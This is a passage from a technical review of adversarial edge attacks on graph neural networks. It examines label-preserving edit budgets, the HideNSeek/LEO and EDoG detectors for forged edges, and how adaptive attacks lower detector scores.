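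The Bayes classifier also assumes that every edge came from the CSBM, so an observer who suspects forgery should reason differently. If every edge is assumed genuine, the node with three neighbours in class one and four forged neighbours in class two has odds of about 4.2 to 1 in favour of class two. But such a mixed neighbourhood is rare in an unedited graph, while a node with three neighbours in its own class and none in the other is common. If an observer knew that attackers had added exactly four cross-class edges to more than about 4 per cent of the nodes, class one would again be the better guess. A model that kept its original prediction would then be correct, even though it would be over-robust by the definition of Gosch and colleagues.

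Research on robust community detection treats the original classes as correct even after the edits. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) points out that changing a vanishing fraction of edges can make some algorithms output labels unrelated to the true ones, and treats this as a failure of the algorithms. In *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) study a two-class block model without features, where an adversary may add or remove up to ηn edges in a graph of n nodes. They prove that, for a small enough constant η, their algorithm recovers the original classes with nearly the best accuracy possible on the unedited graph, as n grows.

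Their result matters when the edges contain enough information to identify communities better than guessing would. This requires dλ² > 1, where d is the average degree and λ = (p − q)/(p + q). Gosch and colleagues chose values that give dλ² = 1.48, so communities in graphs like theirs are detectable from the edges alone.

The theorem is nevertheless compatible with the experiments, because it concerns average accuracy over all nodes. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, an attacker with 50 edits can add four false edges to each of 12 nodes. An algorithm could misclassify all 12 and lose only about 1 per cent of its accuracy. It can still recover the large communities, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will label a chosen target correctly.

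### The second graph model

The results could also depend on how the CSBM generates edges. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that its node degrees do not follow a power law, but note that most nodes have few neighbours, as in Cora. They rejected a version that can match any degree distribution because it needs every node's expected degree in advance, so it cannot add new nodes.

"Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning" repeats its contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) experiments on graphs from a contextual Barabási–Albert model with community structure (CBA). Nodes arrive one at a time, and each makes two links, preferring nodes that already have many neighbours and nodes in its own class. This produces a power-law degree distribution. As in the CSBM, inserting edges between classes and deleting edges within a class change the Bayes classifier's answer fastest, and the degree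 of over-robustness is similar.

The second model also allowed a fair evaluation of Nettack's degree test. Applying the test barely changed over-robustness at any of the budgets tried. For a GCN at K = 0.1, with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness increased.

The CBA addresses the worry about degree distributions, but like the CSBM it assumes two classes, Gaussian features and a preference for links within a class. New nodes in the CBA also nearly always have two neighbours, so it provides little evidence about targets with many neighbours. As in the CSBM, each node's class comes before its edges, so the objection that forged edges leave the real label unchanged still applies.

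### Choosing a budget that preserves the label

If the label depends partly on the edges, the edit budget should depend on the target's neighbourhood. In graphs where linked nodes tend to share a class, a simple rule is to count the target's neighbours in its own class, subtract the number in the most common other class, and allow fewer edits than the difference. The target's original class then remains the most common among its neighbours. A node with three neighbours in its own class and none in any other could receive two edits, while a node with one neighbour could receive none.

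This rule is much stricter than usual practice. In Cora, the average node has 3.16 neighbours in its own class and 0.74 in all others, so the rule would typically permit one or two edits. The benchmark of Ngo and colleagues allows up to five, and its attacks were most successful on Cora targets with a single neighbour, which the rule would exclude. The rule ignores node features, so researchers could relax it if a model trained without edges already classifies the target confidently. The rule does not suit networks where links between classes are common, such as the Wikipedia graphs.

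Limiting the edits at each node relative to its degree is a rougher alternative that does not require knowing every neighbour's label. Gosch and colleagues, in their work on adversarial training, cite the risk that edits change the correct label as a reason to add local limits to a global budget. Such limits matter more in training than in testing, because a model trained to keep its prediction on every graph the budget allows learns to ignore edges that should have changed it. When models are tested with a strong attack, a loose budget distorts their ranking much less, although it can still exaggerate how often they are wrong.

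If the label is a fact that edges cannot alter, such as a paper's subject as judged by experts who read it, even a complete rewiring preserves it. The budget then has to be based on which edits the attacker is able to make or what an observer would notice. A large budget is legitimate in that case, but no model can be expected to recover the label from edges the attacker has replaced.

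## Whether a trained detector finds the edits

A budget based on what an observer would notice depends on how capable that observer is. The statistical tests in earlier sections represent an observer who compares only a few summary statistics. Jo and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They showed that an attacker can easily pass such tests, then proposed HideNSeek, a noticeability score based on a model that learns to recognise false edges.

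### Lowering the score without losing the damage

Jo and colleagues tested four existing measures: KS tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and node homophily, and a likelihood-ratio test on degrees like Nettack's. They attacked Cora with PGD at attack rates of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 per cent. For each rate and measure, they also built an adaptive version of the attack:

1. Run PGD with four times the budget and ignore noticeability. At a 4 per cent rate, this gives about 844 candidate edges for an attack that will use 211.
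2. Add the candidate that leaves the noticeability score lowest, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The adaptive versions scored 64 to 100 per cent lower than ordinary PGD across the four measures, and at least 97 per cent lower on three of them. The damage, measured by the accuracy of the attacked model, shrank by at most two percentage points. It grew for the clustering test and the likelihood-ratio test, which is possible because PGD only approximates the most harmful set of edges.

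They call a measure "bypassable" if an attacker can greatly reduce the score and still do almost as much harm, and "overlooking" if the score stays near zero even when the attacker has edited a considerable share of the edges. To test for overlooking, they took the edges that PGD chose at a 20 per cent attack rate and added them one by one, always choosing the least noticeable. The scores stayed near zero until the attack rate reached 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the measure. None of the four tests found a significant difference until the rate exceeded 10 per cent, or about 530 false edges.

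A measure can be bypassable and still be sensitive enough to flag an attack. For example, an attacker may be able to lower the score from 0.9 to 0.5 without weakening the attack, but 0.5 may still be high enough to raise an alarm.

The result for the likelihood-ratio test does not apply directly to Nettack, because Jo and colleagues counted a difference as significant at p = 0.05 and Nettack uses a much stricter cutoff. That cutoff would have stopped the attack earlier unless the edits' effects on the average log degree cancelled out. The first experiment also used only one graph and one attack method.

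### How LEO scores an edge

HideNSeek relies on a model called LEO (learnable edge scorer), which gives each pair of nodes a score. A high score means that the pair probably had an edge in the original graph. LEO has three modules:

- A GNN computes a representation of each node from the edited graph, and a further layer turns the representations of two nodes into a score for the pair.
- Another GNN does the same on a graph that LEO builds itself by linking each node to the nodes most similar to it. False edges in the edited graph affect this module less directly.
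- A proximity module compares the two nodes without a GNN, for example by the cosine similarity of their features.

The final score is a weighted average of the three,

$$f(u,v)=a_G\,s_G(u,v)+a_S\,s_S(u,v)+a_P\,s_P(u,v)$$

where s is a module's score and the weights a add up to one. LEO learns to set the weights separately for each pair, so it can rely less on similarity where linked nodes have little in common.

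LEO trains on the edited graph alone, without labels showing which edges are false. It uses every edge, including the attacker's, as an example of a genuine edge, and draws an equal number of unlinked pairs at random as examples of non-edges. To limit the harm from the attacker's edges, LEO drops the lowest-scoring edges from the genuine examples in each round of training. It does not filter the non-edges, because deleted edges make up a tiny share of all unlinked pairs.

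Trained this way, LEO is essentially a link predictor. It learns to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from random pairs, and gives low scores to edges that resemble random pairs. This works well if harmful edges join nodes that would not normally be linked. Harmful edges between nodes that could plausibly be linked would be much harder to detect.

A detector can also learn from edges that an attack algorithm has generated. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes one such detector, which treats adversarial and genuine edges as coming from different distributions. The aim is to avoid relying on a hand-picked property that an adaptive attacker can preserve, but the detector may then depend on which attacks its designers used.

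### From edge scores to one number

HideNSeek summarises LEO's scores as an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen original edge scores higher than a randomly chosen attack edge, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the original edge scores higher}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{original edges}\times\text{attack edges}}$$

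An AUROC of 1 means that LEO ranks every original edge above every attack edge. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A higher value means a more noticeable attack.

Suppose a detector scores three original edges 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two attack edges 0.6 and 0.2. The original edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an original edge and an attack edge. The exception is the pair with scores 0.3 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

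The curve gives the same result. To draw it, we go through the five edges from the highest score to the lowest and, after each one, plot the share of original edges passed so far against the share of attack edges passed so far.

| Edge score | Kind of edge | Share of attack edges passed | Share of original edges passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | original | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | original | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | attack | 1/2 | 2/3 |
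| 0.3 | original | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | attack | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1 = 5/6.

The AUROC remains informative when attack edges are rare. At a 2 per cent attack rate, Cora has 105 attack edges and 5,278 original ones. A detector that called every edge genuine would be right 98 per cent of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it would give every edge the same score. Adding more original edges with the same spread of scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, whereas adding more untouched nodes shrinks the KS gap in degrees.

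Jo and colleagues cannot have used the formulas they print for the two axes. The printed horizontal axis is the share of the edges passed so far that belong to the edited graph. If an attack only inserts edges, this share is always 1 and the area under the curve is zero. But their reported scores are mostly around 0.9, which makes sense under the standard definition.

HideNSeek also cannot score an attack that only deletes edges. It ranks the edges that appear in either graph and counts deleted edges as original ones, so such an attack leaves no attack edges to rank and the AUROC is undefined. In the six-node graph, this happens for both the deleted bridge (B) and the deleted triangle edge (T). It would also happen for CD-ATTACK on large graphs, where the attack inserts no edges.

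The swap (S) has an AUROC of 0.93 when feature similarity replaces LEO and the features encode the class. Six of the seven original edges have similarity 1, while the bridge and both inserted edges have similarity 0. The original edge has the higher similarity in 12 of the 14 pairings of an original edge with an inserted one, and the other two are ties.

### Six graphs and five attacks

Jo and colleagues tested LEO on three citation networks, LastFMAsia (a friendship network of 7,624 users of a music service), and two networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. The attacks were random insertions, DICE, PGD, Structack and Metattack, each at a rate of 10 per cent. Two of the thirty combinations of network and attack were not possible because Structack could not place enough edges on Squirrel and Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia.

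The evaluation compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges. Two used similarity between nodes, three were logistic regressions on degree, clustering or homophily, and six used GNNs. LEO had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, including one tie. Three of its five losses were under the PGD attack. The table compares LEO with four of the simpler scorers under that attack.

| Graph | LEO | Feature similarity | Degree | Clustering | Homophily |
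|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.630 | 0.731 |
| Citeseer | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Cora-ML | 0.930 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.808 |
| LastFMAsia | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.252 | 0.697 | 0.896 |
| Chameleon | 0.880 | 0.586 | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel | 0.926 | 0.524 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.759 |

Six of the eleven alternatives did better than LEO on Chameleon, where a regression on degrees alone did best, and four did better on Squirrel. LEO's other losses, on Squirrel with DICE and Metattack, were by less than 0.01. Linked pages in these two networks often belong to different classes, so feature similarity detects edits little better than chance, while most of PGD's edges can be identified from the degrees of their endpoints.

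On LastFMAsia, however, the degree model ranks PGD's edges above the original ones about three times out of four. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.75, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse it. LEO's main advantage is consistency, since its lowest score across all 28 combinations was 0.853.

Structack's designers checked it against KS tests on degrees and clustering, but it was the most noticeable of the five attacks under LEO on all three citation networks, with scores from 0.941 to 0.965. The attack links nodes of low centrality, and the degree model alone reaches 0.837 to 0.924 on those graphs. The LEO scores are for a rate of 10 per cent, far above the rate at which Structack passed its designers' tests, so the two results do not contradict each other. They suggest that choosing nodes of low centrality, which keeps the effect on the whole graph small, can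 make the individual edges easy to detect.

On Cora, LEO detected Metattack's edits and random insertions equally well, with an AUROC of 0.894 for both. Metattack does far more damage than random edits, so an attack can evidently be more harmful without being easier for LEO to detect.

Jo and colleagues also adapted the method to altered node features. On Cora, a trained scorer reached between 0.769 and 0.944, depending on the attack and its rate, compared with between 0.522 and 0.765 for a score based on Nettack's rule about which words occur together.

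### How hard HideNSeek is to bypass

For the main comparison of noticeability measures, Jo and colleagues ran PGD at a 10 per cent rate on each graph and added its edges one by one. The ordinary version added them in random order. The adaptive version added the same edges in the order that kept the measure lowest. They plotted noticeability against the accuracy of a GCN trained on the clean graph, and defined

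$$\text{bypass rate}=1-\frac{\text{area under the adaptive curve}}{\text{area under the ordinary curve}}$$

A rate of zero means that the attacker gained nothing by adapting. HideNSeek had the lowest rate on every graph, and the researchers describe it as "0.38× to 5.75× less bypassable" than the next-best measure. On LastFMAsia, its rate was 85 per cent lower than that of the KS test on degrees, which matches the upper figure if "5.75× less" means that the KS test's rate was 6.75 times as high. Read the same way, the lower figure means that HideNSeek's rate was about 28 per cent below that of the next-best measure.

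HideNSeek also gave considerable scores at an attack rate of 2 per cent, where the older measures stayed close to zero, but the scales differ. A KS gap starts at zero and grows as edits accumulate, while an AUROC depends on how suspicious the average attack edge is, however few there are. A single false edge that scores below 90 per cent of the original edges gives an AUROC of 0.9. The researchers wanted this sensitivity, but it does not mean that a defender could tell that graph from a clean one.

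The different scales also affect the bypass rates. If adapting the attack lowers the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.5, LEO becomes useless but its score falls by only 44 per cent, whereas a KS gap that becomes useless falls by nearly 100 per cent. The published formula does not correct for this. If 0.5 counted as zero, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would be a reduction of 25 per cent instead of 11, so HideNSeek's advantage may be smaller than it appears from the bypass rates.

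A more serious weakness is that the adaptive attacker had little freedom. He could only reorder edges that PGD had already selected without regard to LEO, and by the end he had added all of them. In the earlier test on Cora, he could choose a quarter of a larger pool. Jo and colleagues considered generating new edges for every budget but found it too slow. Their result shows that HideNSeek is harder to bypass by reordering PGD's edges, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who searches all pairs of nodes for edges that LEO would score highly.

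Mujkanovic and colleagues, whose call for adaptive attacks Jo and colleagues cite, set a much higher standard. Their attacker follows gradients through the defence itself, replacing any step that has no useful gradient with a similar one that does. Against HideNSeek, such an attacker would add LEO's scores to its objective and account for LEO retraining on the edited graph. Since LEO treats most edges it is given as genuine, some false edges might even make others look normal.

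A defence called SVD-GCN looked much weaker once it was tested against a better adaptive attack. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only the graph's dominant patterns, which removes most of Nettack's edits. Its designers tried an adaptive attack and found only moderate damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues spent about three days developing a better one, which brought accuracy on Cora-ML below 24 per cent with a budget of 2 per cent. They also note that Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods of detecting adversarial images. No published study appears to have made a comparable attempt to evade HideNSeek.

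### What a defender can compute

Computing the AUROC requires knowing which edges belong to the original graph. An attacker has this information and can use HideNSeek to check an attack before carrying it out, but a defender who had it could find the edits by comparing the two edge lists. HideNSeek is therefore a way to evaluate attacks, and only LEO, which needs just the edited graph, could serve as a detector.

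Jo and colleagues tested that use by deleting the edges with the lowest scores before training a classifier. They compared LEO with four other filters that removed the same number of edges. LEO improved a GCN and two models designed to be robust, RGCN and MedianGCN. In the best case, accuracy was 12.4 per cent higher than with the next-best filter. The researchers attribute this figure to MedianGCN, but the chart they cite is for RGCN.

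A detector used for pruning can make some mistakes, because losing some genuine edges does little harm if the false ones go too. Accusing someone of forging an edge requires a lower false-positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of false edges and flags 10 per cent of genuine ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.9 allows. On Cora at a 2 per cent attack rate, it would flag 74 false edges and 528 genuine ones, so about seven in eight of the flagged edges would be genuine. If an attacker had inserted just five edges around one node, the same detector would flag three or four of them along with the same 528 genuine edges.

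HideNSeek provides no threshold for deciding whether a graph has been attacked. The score is undefined on a clean graph because there are no attack edges to rank. LEO would still give some genuine edges low scores, so a defender would need to know how many low-scoring edges to expect on a clean graph.

*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier detector, assumes that the defender has only the edited graph, because "otherwise the task would become trivial". It trains a model to generate graphs from small samples of the edited one. If five of Cora's edges are false, a random sample of 200 edges has less than a 20 per cent chance of including any of them, so most samples contain no false edges. The detector treats edges to which the trained model assigns a low probability as suspicious.

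This works less well when the attacker adds many edges, because more samples contain false edges. But adding many edges to one node makes them stand out, so the pipeline also includes outlier detection. Xu and colleagues exploit this trade-off between using few edges and keeping each one inconspicuous. A link-prediction step filters out suspicious edges before the generator trains.

The EDoG paper tested edge insertions on Cora, Citeseer, a company's private graph of transaction rules and synthetic graphs. The attacks ranged from a single edge to 5 per cent of all edges. Some were targeted, whereas the five attacks used to test LEO all spread their edits over the graph. EDoG's AUROC was above 0.8 without information about the attack and around 0.85 with it. For targets with more than ten neighbours, the outlier detector alone had an AUROC above 0.9.

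Xu and colleagues also report that an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the pipeline rarely succeeded. This is encouraging, but they tested their own method, as SVD-GCN's designers had.

### Evading one detector and not another

One detector may find an attack that another misses. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, for example, describes an attack that moves inputs towards representations typical of a wrong class. A detector that checks how typical an input is of its predicted class then finds nothing unusual.

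On the GraphAny model, this evasion cut the attack's success rate to 1.5 per cent of inputs, compared with 38 per cent for an ordinary attack with the same budget, which the detector caught every time. On GFT, the evasive attack succeeded on 66 per cent of inputs and passed the class-based detector. Two further checks fell to AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.54, little better than chance, but a test of how well the representations fit the overall distribution of clean ones still detected it. With that test as the monitor, no attack in the study both fooled the model and escaped detection.

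A researcher using only the class-based detector would have called the attack on GFT stealthy. HideNSeek has the same limitation, because a low score would mean only that LEO, trained in a particular way on a particular graph, could not separate the false edges from the others. A regression on degrees might still separate them, as on Chameleon.

### People, fixed rules and trained models

For images, researchers can ask people whether they notice the changes. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) showed participants original and attacked pictures, and also trained classifiers to tell the two apart by their frequency patterns. Participants rated pictures attacked with SimBA-DCT nearly the same as originals. For two other attacks, more than half of the participants called the changes very visible. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious.

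People can at least investigate individual edges in a graph. A fraud analyst might know that two customers live on different continents, or that one opened an account yesterday. This information is often missing from the graph, so neither a KS test nor LEO can use it. However, the analyst can check only a few cases and needs a way to choose them.

A fixed rule can check the whole graph consistently and with little computation, but an attacker can also compute it exactly, which is why the four older measures were so easy to evade. A trained model combines features and connections to score every edge, and the analyst can use those scores to find suspicious edges. Its output is harder for an attacker to anticipate, but it takes more computation to run and its failures are harder to predict.

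Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have been slow to test attacks against trained detectors. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* calls Nettack "virtually undetectable" because it makes few changes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* limits the attacker only by a budget. Liu et al. (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, argue that their attack is unnoticeable partly because the injected nodes resemble existing ones and so preserve homophily. That may help against pruning defences, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would evade a trained detector, which can also use degrees, clustering and the rest of the neighbourhood.
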